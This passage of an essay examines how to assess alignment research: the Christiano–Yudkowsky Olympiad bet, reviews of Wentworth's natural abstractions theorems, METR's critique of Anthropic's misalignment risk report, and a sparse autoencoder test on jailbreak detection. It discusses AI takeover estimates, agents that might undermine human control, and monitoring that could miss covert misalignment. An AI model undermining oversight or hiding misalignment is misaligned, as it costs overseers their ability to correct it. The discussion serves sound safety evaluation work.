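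Two people can disagree deeply about a premise and still make similar forecasts for the next four years, so an evaluator may learn little from a researcher's short-term forecasts about whether their worldview is right.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which secondary school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the contest, and working under its time limits, would reach the gold medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Both thought this was unlikely. Christiano raised his first guess to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

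In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results. Christiano had clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the contest, not just by the end of the year. One commenter at first doubted that the OpenAI result met the terms, but the market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed that this was right.

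The likelihood ratio measures how far this should move someone who began undecided. It is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave:

16% ÷ 8% = 2

Someone who started with even odds on whose model was better should therefore move to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only to 52% for Christiano. Christiano counted these updates as one bit and one eighth of a bit of "epistemic credit", where each bit doubles one person's weight relative to the other's.

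The 67% is probably too high, because a few hours' thought about a mathematics contest isn't a fair sample of each man's whole model. Christiano acknowledged this after a commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 instead of 2, which would move an undecided person only to 51%. He moved his own suggestion to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

Still, he planned to change his own views substantially if there was a gold. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. By Bayes' rule, the second change implies he thought a gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if it would be soft. The ratio of these two likelihoods is 2.3, slightly larger than the ratio between the two men's forecasts.

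Three details of the result support a smaller change. First, Christiano had said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problem, and neither of the 2025 systems solved problem 6. Second, another AI system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so gold was not a sudden jump. Third, Christiano had expected a gold to show that engineering effort mattered more than the smooth scaling of machine learning, but OpenAI said, in a statement Redwood Research quoted on its blog, that its system was a language model, not a specialised mathematics program, and was part of the company's main push towards general intelligence. That is closer to the route Christiano had always expected AI to take, even if it arrived sooner than he expected.

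An undecided person should probably end up between 51% and 67%, closer to 51%. The result is some evidence that progress comes in jumps, but much better evidence that AI was advancing faster than Christiano had expected.

Christiano had said in advance that the bet was a "brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also said it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of which underlying models had led to the disagreement.

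Later progress in mathematics is more relevant to continuity than the bet. Christiano had predicted in 2021 that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and he thought Yudkowsky's view implied a quick jump. AI went from silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 to gold in July 2025, and by late 2026 it was producing hundreds of original research results. Two years is slow for Yudkowsky's view and fast for Christiano's, and they had not agreed beforehand on how many years would support each view.

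The outcome provides almost no evidence about alignment. Someone who expected the sharp left turn and someone who thought it absurd could both have given gold a 16% chance, in which case the likelihood ratio between their views would be 1. The main discussion in the 2021 series of why alignment might generalise less readily than capabilities was between Yudkowsky and Shah, and they made no bet on it.

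### Does a forecasting record measure research skill?

There is a reasonable case that accurate forecasting reflects research skill. In Nanda's account of research taste, exploration largely consists of guessing which experiments will teach the most, and someone who often guesses right probably understands the systems involved. Forecasts are also harder to fudge than explanations after the event. Knowledge of a field shows up in forecasts about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on its 2022 survey of 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) about future risks. On four AI benchmarks that have since resolved, the experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

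But one bet is far too little evidence. Suppose the correct probability is 16% for each of a series of similar questions, and one forecaster says 16% while the other says 8%. Each question would favour the better forecaster by about a twentieth of a bit on average, so an observer would need about 87 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 between them. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding one question to bet on.

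Independent questions are also scarce, because one underlying trend can decide many of them. Here are the four AI questions from the tournament, where the last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters':

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on the MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on the QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
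| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts were the better forecasters of AI. But all four outcomes came largely from language models improving faster than people expected. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

Forecasting also draws on abilities that have little to do with research. To predict the Olympiad well, it helped to know how often the organisers set problems that a computer can solve by brute force. One commenter under the bet, who had helped select problems for a similar contest, pointed out that a fairly narrow program might have solved five of the six problems in 2015. Another commenter put the chance of a gold medal at 30%, almost twice Yudkowsky's figure, and when asked why, offered only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. That commenter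 beat Yudkowsky on this question by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but hardly anyone would hire an alignment researcher on that basis.

Inside information also improves forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Those leaders could see models that the public could not, so their accuracy is weak evidence of skill at anything else.

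An evaluator also cannot use short-term accuracy to decide whose worldview to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

Forecasts about a researcher's own experiments would be more useful for judging the researcher. A team that runs several experiments a week could collect a hundred such forecasts within a year, and they would test the judgement the team uses in its work. Like the Olympiad result, they would not show whether the agenda matters.

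### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, and two months later told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the lecture at length. These are the estimates Christiano has published since the bet:

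| Date | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% for transformative AI by 2040; 30% for a hard takeoff | Before the Olympiad result |
| September 2026 | 4% for loss of control within one year; 15% within three | All things considered |
| 9 November 2026 | "something like a coin flip" for a takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible |
| 16 November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of a takeover within one year | None stated |
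| 16 November 2026 | About one third for superintelligence within one year | Developers do not slow down |

The September figures come from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and the last two come from the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

The rise between September and November may be smaller than it looks. As a ratio, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so his one-year estimate might hardly have moved. The coin flip applies only if nobody slows down, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15%. But his overall three-year estimate had probably gone up. For it to have stayed at 15%, he would have to think full-speed development at most 30% likely, and he also said the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed development sharply. He had reasons for a change, including the hundreds of mathematical results reported from OpenAI and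 Anthropic systems in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). However, he had warned in September that he had no model that produced precise or stable numbers.

The change since 2022 is much larger, and most of it is about timing. Christiano now thinks that once AI can fully automate AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. The mechanism is the one he described in 2021, in which AI speeds up its own development and each doubling takes less time than the one before, though the result sounds like Yudkowsky's hard takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly says in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

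ARC's research on eliciting latent knowledge is a good test of whether this should change people's view of his earlier work. Its arguments considered one small training step at a time, and development that is fast by the calendar can still consist of small steps, so an argument that was sound in 2022 is still sound. But if ARC needed ten years to solve the problem and may now have two, it is less likely to finish in time. That lowers q in the formula p × q × v even though no one at ARC has become a worse researcher, which is a reason not to treat q as a measure of skill.

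Training from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, is a harder case. He now worries that training AI agents to maximize reward may motivate them to undermine human control, and Patel reports that he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. Someone who had hoped that human feedback would be enough should expect less from it. His worry doesn't make the original experiments any worse, because they showed that a system could learn from people's judgements. It would count against their execution only if the researchers had claimed more.

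Christiano's change of mind has more effect on people who borrowed his premises. Dewey, for example, had counted on failures appearing early enough for developers to go back to MIRI's kind of theory, and a six-month intelligence explosion would leave little time for that. A funder who still accepts Dewey's reasoning and finds Christiano's new evidence convincing should therefore put more value on doing the theory in advance, even though nobody has learned anything new about the quality of MIRI's papers.

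## Reviews of John Wentworth's natural abstractions work

Open Philanthropy's advisers gave MIRI's papers low marks, but nobody could be sure how much the advisers' doubts about MIRI's premises had affected those marks. The reviews of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions are easier to interpret because the four reviewers liked the aims of his agenda. They published close readings of its mathematics in 2023 and found that it supported much less than he had led readers to expect.

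### The natural abstraction hypothesis

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, short high-level summaries of the world exist, and many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the position of each hair, because effects that small get lost in noise before they reach the mouse. A robot with quite different goals could ignore the hairs for the same reason. There is some evidence that machines converge with people in this way. Image-generating networks contain something like the concept of a tree, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned concepts that human chess players use.

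If the hypothesis holds for advanced AI, alignment becomes easier. In the best case, human values are among the concepts that most AI systems learn anyway, and developers mainly have to point a system at them. Even if human values are not among those concepts, the system would still have simple internal representations of many human concepts, which people might be able to find and read. If the hypothesis is false, a capable system might think in terms that nobody can follow. Soares raised this possibility as one of his objections to ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

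Wentworth also proposes that, mathematically, these shared concepts consist of redundant information, meaning information that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, an observer could work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, using the average motion of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. But nobody could work out the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch, so minds are unlikely to keep track of that velocity.

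### The Telephone theorem

The Telephone theorem, an early result of the agenda, is easiest to understand through the children's game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each person hears only the person before them, and parts of the message get garbled. Any part still intact far down a very long line must be passing from person to person almost perfectly, because a part that degraded a little at each step would have disappeared by then.

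The formal version concerns a Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, with one variable for each player's version of the message. For any such chain (with variables that are discrete or absolutely continuous), there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that

P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)) for every t,

and fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability as t grows. The equation means that fₜ(Xₜ) is a summary of Xₜ that keeps everything Xₜ reveals about the start of the chain. Convergence means that the summary eventually stops changing.

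To prove this, let fₜ(Xₜ) be the prediction about X₀ that someone would make from Xₜ. The mutual information between X₀ and Xₜ, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other, never rises along the chain and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has nearly leveled off, someone who sees a later variable can predict X₀ almost as well as someone who sees an earlier one, and their predictions nearly agree.

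Suppose the message is two bits, and each person repeats the first bit perfectly but flips the second 10% of the time. The second bit is still right about 76% of the time after 3 steps, but only about 51% of the time after 20, barely better than chance. In the limit, the second bit tells you nothing about the original message, so the summary is just the first bit.

The theorem covers only the limit, so it doesn't apply to step 3, where the second bit is still useful. It also doesn't guarantee a *short* summary. If everyone repeated the whole message perfectly, the summary would be the whole message. Wentworth's critics complained about both gaps.

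### Chan, Lang and Jenner's review

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner began by working out what Wentworth was claiming. He had spread his ideas over many posts, and readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a proved result. The reviewers met him to check their understanding, shared a draft with him, and split the agenda's main ideas into nine smaller claims. One claim is that the concepts that different minds share are roughly discrete, so minds will track a gear's speed and its temperature but not an arbitrary blend of the two.

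The reviewers then wrote formal proofs of two results whose proofs Wentworth had sketched about a year and a half earlier, but which nobody had written out in full. Chan proved the Telephone theorem. Lang proved a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which roughly shows that if a large, sparsely connected system has a short summary, most of the system follows a well-understood type of probability distribution called an exponential family. Wentworth had also hoped to show that natural abstractions lead to distributions of this type, but he told the reviewers that his proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the statement itself was wrong too.

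After doing this work on Wentworth's behalf, the reviewers listed what they thought was missing:

- **Encoding:** the theorems measure how much information two minds share but ignore how each mind stores it. If one mind holds a message and another holds a version scrambled by a function that is practically impossible to reverse, they have the same information, yet the second can't read the message.
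- **Choice of variables:** if two particles are always both on the left or both on the right, their positions contain redundant information. Physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy can vanish.
- **Infinite limits:** the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theorem about what survives at infinite distance leaves out the gear's speed.
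- **Short summaries:** Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that the world has low-dimensional summaries at large distances. The reviewers believed this about the world, but pointed out that the theorems didn't address how short the summaries were.

The reviewers also thought progress had been limited, and were not convinced by Wentworth's claim that the core theory was "80% nailed down". He considered the hypothesis mostly an empirical claim and had developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. By the time of the review there had been no major tests, while interpretability researchers were already comparing what different networks learn, with mixed results.

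The reviewers ended with doubts about Wentworth's method. They thought he relied on intuition and examples where they wanted precise statements, ran few experiments, and seldom connected his ideas to existing work. He had hoped a mathematician would tidy up his sketch on redundant information, but nobody had.

### Which criticisms depend on the difficulty of alignment

| Criticism | Needs a view on how hard alignment is? | Wentworth's reply |
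|---|---|---|
| The theorems ignore encoding | No | Agreed, and had been working mainly on this |
| The definitions depend on the choice of variables | No | Disagreed |
| The theorems cover only infinite limits | No | Agreed |
| No theorem shows that the summaries are short | No | Basically agreed |
| Interpretability researchers already study what he says they neglect | No | Disagreed |
| There is too little precision | Partly, because it depends on how much time is left | Agreed in part |
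| There are few experiments | Partly, for the same reason | Runs them when they help him find the answer |
| Abstraction may not be the right first step for agent foundations | Partly, because it depends on what a solution requires | Thought people would see this only after failing at the problem themselves |
| A theory of abstraction probably wouldn't speed up the whole field | Partly, for the same reason | Thought success more likely than they did |

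Someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it nearly impossible could agree on the first five rows. The reviewers also accepted much of the case for the agenda. They thought abstractions were an important direction for alignment, were glad someone was working on them, and agreed that whether the hypothesis is true would make a crucial difference to how hard alignment is.

Wentworth conceded a lot, saying he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the short summaries basically proven. He later said that extending the theory to finite systems had turned out harder than he expected. But he defended his loose style, arguing that researchers should add formality only once they have found the right formalism, and that academics spend too much effort making their work defensible. One reviewer agreed that this was a real problem in academia, but replied that more precision would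 help Wentworth reach useful results *faster*. The reviewer shared Wentworth's goal but disagreed about how to reach it, and an evaluator can argue about that disagreement without first settling how dangerous AI is.

Wentworth and the reviewer did not settle how to choose the variables. Wentworth thought that physics determines the right ones, because things mostly affect their neighbours, so nobody would naturally group five distant patches of space together. The reviewer answered that the centre of mass of many particles does something similar and seems a perfectly reasonable description.

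One reviewer later wrote that the critiques still stood but the review had failed to convey the main disagreement. Wentworth and the reviewers hardly seemed to differ in the comments, yet his writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's view. A list of technical gaps can hide this difference in optimism, because a researcher can accept every item and still be far more confident than their results justify.

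### Soares's review

Soares published a review soon afterwards. He had spent a long time questioning Wentworth, including on a trip together that airline trouble stretched to about 36 hours. He shared Wentworth's pessimism about alignment and had pursued much the same idea at MIRI without success.

Soares's version of the idea starts with a box of gas. Someone who knew the starting conditions perfectly and had unlimited computing power could predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time later. Anyone lacking either, however intelligent, can do no better than a standard statistical distribution based on the gas's average energy. Even a superintelligence would therefore need something like the concept of energy. Soares hoped that ordinary concepts such as "tree" and "window" might work similarly, so that people could recognise them inside an AI.

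Soares liked the question but found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". Wentworth had offered him a theorem about which information survives when someone repeatedly resamples the variables in a system. Soares questioned him closely and learned that it applied only to an infinite collection of variables, and he could find no version that worked as an approximation for finite ones. The world contains only finitely many windows, so he couldn't see what the theorem could teach him about the concept of a window. Wentworth had said he was aiming for the virtues of a physicist, not a mathematician. Soares replied that physicists use equations that work in finite cases and ignore complaints about infinity, whereas this theorem worked only at infinity.

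Soares also thought that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary exists, whereas Wentworth needed to explain why the world so often allows one. When Soares told him this, Wentworth agreed that it was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him.

Wentworth claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market will sometimes pass up a certain gain. Of Soares's objections, his objection to this claim is the easiest to check. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The next deal would give Alice $3 and cost Bob $1, and Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two capable reasoners would accept both deals and even things out between themselves, or sign a contract beforehand. Wentworth appeared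 to change his mind during the conversation and later said that Soares's written account did not importantly misrepresent him.

Soares separates execution quality from research taste more explicitly than any other reviewer discussed so far. He called some of the technical work shoddy and said Wentworth drew wrong conclusions from it, then built on them. But he was on balance enthusiastic about the research because he thought Wentworth had good research intuitions, which he considered harder to acquire than the habit of not reading too much into one's results. He probably already held both opinions when he praised natural abstractions in July 2022 as work on the right problem, because the conversations took place more than a year before he published the review.

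A funder would have learned less from the same complaints if they had come from an opponent of the agenda. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an opponent would be unimpressed by 70% of well-executed work and 90% of badly executed work, while a sympathiser would be unimpressed by 20% and 80%. A funder who starts at even odds should become 56% confident that the work is badly executed if the opponent is unimpressed, and 80% confident if the sympathiser is. Soares wanted the theorems to work because he hoped to use them, so his disappointment is hard to attribute to his worldview.

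A reader might discount Soares's review a little, because someone who has failed at a problem may be hard to please when another person attempts it, and because he admitted that he never fully understood the mathematics. He had also read Chan, Lang and Jenner's review before he published, but he seems to have reached the complaint about finite systems independently, since his conversations with Wentworth came first.

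People disagreed about whether Wentworth had oversold his results. A commenter who had asked him about his progress every month or two said Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative, and did not feel misled. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him similar caveats and oversold the results anyway. Soares had suggested a charitable reading, that Wentworth meant the theorems only as suggestive, but Wentworth rejected it when commenting on a draft. Wentworth said his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak when they talked, but he doubted that this explained the whole difference.

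### The agenda since 2023

From late 2023, Wentworth worked mainly on natural latents, which he developed with David Lorell. A latent is a hidden variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes. For example, a room's temperature explains why several thermometers agree. A latent is natural if it accounts for everything the observations have in common and if an observer could also recover it from only some of them. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell showed that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate a latent into another agent's terms. They also applied the result to scientific change. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains the interactions between them with new variables, the old theorist can guarantee that natural latents over those parts will carry over to the new theory.

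Wentworth wrote in 2024 that natural latents had basically solved the approximation problem, which was central to both reviews. If so, he had repaired the flaw that Soares called fatal, as Soares guessed someone could. The complaint about encoding is less fully resolved, because Wentworth and Lorell guarantee translation only in principle and acknowledge that the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

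Experiments remained the harder part. In 2024 Wentworth planned to connect theory to practice by building a product and getting feedback from its users. He and Lorell estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth expects to keep working on foundations until very late, and to get feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. He is willing to hand some work to AI, but thinks people will need their own understanding to tell real progress from "slop".

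The survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten researchers work full-time on the agenda. It lists Wentworth and Lorell's paper alongside work by four machine learning researchers on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Evidence for that idea should make an evaluator more confident in Wentworth's premise, but it should not raise their assessment of his execution, because other people produced it without using his theorems.

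### Programmes that set their own standards

Wentworth's replies show a weakness in conditional evaluation. The commenter who defended him paraphrased his usual progress report as saying that he was making progress but had nothing that would definitely convince anyone, which was fine in a field this young. Wentworth told the reviewers that he had many pieces of evidence for the hypothesis, but that outsiders could not necessarily see them. All of this may be true, but an evaluator who accepts it as part of his worldview can no longer find the work bad, because they would expect any lack of visible results.

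The wording of a hypothesis can also be too loose. One commenter noted that Wentworth's claim is about what "most" cognitive systems learn, without saying which systems count. If two systems turn out not to share a concept, a defender can always reply that the hypothesis only covers most systems.

An evaluator can avoid this by accepting a researcher's premises about AI but not their premises about how to grade the work. For example, a funder can assume that minds converge on similar concepts and that alignment is extremely hard, and still ask for evidence that researchers in any camp would accept.

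Proofs are the easiest part of a researcher's work to judge separately from their worldview. Chan and Lang could confirm two theorems, and Wentworth could withdraw a third result, without anyone discussing superintelligence. Both reviews mainly criticized the gap between Wentworth's theorems and his English descriptions of them, rather than the correctness of the theorems. A careful reader can check for that gap too, whatever their views on alignment. Soares thought that alignment researchers did too little of this checking. In his experience, the hard part was reducing a grand claim to a minimal example like Alice and Bob, after which the mistake was obvious.

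Predictions are useful if the researcher makes them before seeing the result and says what would count against them. Wentworth had run some simple experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits, but the reviewers knew of no result that had seriously tested the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Milestones are a rougher check on execution. Wentworth missed his own dates for experiments, and a commenter on his later plans objected that he was making little progress given how close he had said he was. Both points can be assessed without an opinion about alignment. However, most researchers are too optimistic about dates, and this check only applies to those who publish them. A funder who punished every missed milestone would encourage applicants to be vague. It makes more sense to look at what a researcher does after missing one, and Wentworth did at least spend the next period on the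 problem that had held him up.

These checks can also miss good work in progress. Open Philanthropy's reviewers saw little value in two MIRI papers that later led to logical induction, and these checks probably wouldn't have changed their view. An evaluator can use the checks to catch poor execution, but they are much less useful for recognising research taste before it produces results.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

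Chan, Lang and Jenner believed several of Wentworth's claims because of everyday examples and experiments, and objected mainly to treating his theorems as the evidence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took a similar position on a question with more immediate consequences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its argument is a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

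In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) shared Anthropic's view that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Most of Anthropic's argument failed to persuade them, which a reader would miss if told only that METR agreed with Anthropic.

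Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version did help in one respect, since it included examples missing from the public one that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

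METR has made this distinction more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. In November, METR had much better access and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that this risk had been low for the mid-July models, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

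Opinions of Anthropic as a whole depend heavily on worldview. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company is great if the problems are difficult but within the range of its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Whether the report's evidence is adequate also depends on worldview, but less. Suppose an alignment assessment would catch severe misalignment 70% of the time, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing. An optimist who initially put the chance of severe misalignment at 1% should lower it to about 0.3%, and may reasonably feel reassured. A pessimist who started at 30% should lower it only to about 11%, which is still far too high to be reassuring. They will disagree about whether the model is safe to use, but they can agree that the assessment misses three in ten cases of severe misalignment, and both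 can ask Anthropic to improve it.

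## Sparse autoencoders and the blame for disappointing results

METR could fault Anthropic's evidence while agreeing with its conclusion. When research produces disappointing results, an evaluator must instead decide whether the researcher worked badly or worked well from a false premise. Interpretability researchers faced this problem in 2025, when sparse autoencoders, one of their main tools, did worse than a much simpler method on a practical test. Even the team that ran the test, which had helped develop the tool, could not say how much of the failure was its own doing.

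### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it revises at every layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network, and much of it involves working out what the activations mean.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) judged that single neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, though they are the obvious place to start when interpreting a network. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that unrelated concepts share them.

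A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It works as follows:

1. An encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, called latents. Google DeepMind has trained SAEs with about 131,000 of them.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction dᵢ for each latent: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents) as small as possible. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets the balance between them.
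4. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to describe what they have in common. They often give this job to a language model.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2, 2), and the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It could rebuild the activation as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), but training favors 2 × (1, 1), which needs only one active latent. The network may really have a concept in the direction (1, 1), or it may have only the other two concepts and often use them together, in which case the SAE has learned a concept that the network doesn't have.

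Anyone who hopes to make AI safer with SAEs is therefore relying on several premises:

- Activations are combinations of distinct concepts, with only a few active at a time.
- Individual neurons mix these concepts too thoroughly for people to study neurons directly.
- Training for accurate and sparse rebuilding recovers the network's own concepts, instead of others that rebuild the activations just as well.
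- Knowing the concepts lets people do something useful that they could not easily do otherwise.

### Google DeepMind's test against simple probes

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against. In work reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore chose a task that people could score without reference to interpretability. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying.

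They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples, and classifies the request as harmful if the sum is high enough. An SAE probe does the same with a few latents. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar kinds of request but SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

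The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 examples formed an unfamiliar set, drawn from different datasets and using different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, the team included harmless requests that contained harmful text. A user might ask how many words the text contained in the training set, or ask for the text in capitals in the unfamiliar set. The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

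Linear probes were almost perfect. The probability that they ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one was 1.0 for familiar requests and above 0.999 for unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fit it and handled similar requests well, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

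Smith and colleagues offered four explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle.
- The concepts may exist, but the SAEs may not have learned them cleanly.
- The SAEs may be missing some of the relevant concepts altogether.
- The SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so a probe has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

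The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, SAEs have a fundamental problem, but unclean or missing concepts might only mean nobody has trained SAEs well enough yet. The team also said it was less sure than before that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906. He argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone, because a prediction also depends on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these is wrong but cannot deduce which. For example, Newton's followers thought light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it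 travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that this refuted the assumptions behind the prediction only as a whole, and that someone could in principle have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed another assumption.

Duhem thought scientists settle such cases by "good sense", which is close to what alignment researchers call taste. This doesn't much help an evaluator who has to judge a researcher's taste and doesn't share their worldview.

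In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling showed that we can sometimes use probability theory to decide where to place the blame. One of his examples was a nineteenth-century discrepancy between the Moon's observed motion and the motion astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They had assumed that tidal friction made no noticeable difference. Dorling imagined an astronomer with a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the assumption about tides. After learning of the discrepancy, the astronomer should keep a credence of almost 0.9 in the theory but lower the credence in the assumption to about 0.003, because tidal friction could easily cause such a discrepancy and no serious rival to Newton's theory predicted it.

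### Why a believer blames the researcher more

The same method works for a researcher whose project has failed. Suppose two evaluators, a believer and a sceptic, both start with a credence of 0.70 that the researcher's execution is good. The believer has a credence of 0.90 in the premise behind the project, and the sceptic has a credence of 0.20. Both give the project a 0.8 chance of success if the premise is true and the execution is good, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Both also treat execution quality as independent of whether the premise is true.

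When the project fails, the believer should work out how likely each combination was to occur and then fail:

| Premise | Execution | Probability beforehand | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Good | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.126 |
| True | Poor | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| False | Good | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| False | Poor | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 |

The products add up to 0.459. The rows with good execution contribute 0.189 of this, so the believer's credence in good execution falls to 0.189 ÷ 0.459, or about 0.41. The believer's credence in the premise falls much less, from 0.90 to about 0.80. For the sceptic, the same calculation gives credences of about 0.66 in good execution and 0.10 in the premise.

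So the believer judges the researcher more harshly, although both evaluators started with the same opinion of the researcher and saw the same failure. The believer thought a good researcher would probably succeed, while the sceptic expected the project to fail however well the researcher worked, so the sceptic learns little about the researcher from the failure. This is roughly the reverse of the better-known tendency to doubt the quality of a study whose conclusion is surprising.

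A funder who asks for references should keep in mind that when a believer in the agenda has seen only that a project failed, their low opinion of the researcher comes partly from their confidence in the premise. Soares's criticism of Wentworth's theorems counted for more because he liked the agenda, but he had also examined the theorems and could say what was wrong with them.

### What can break the tie

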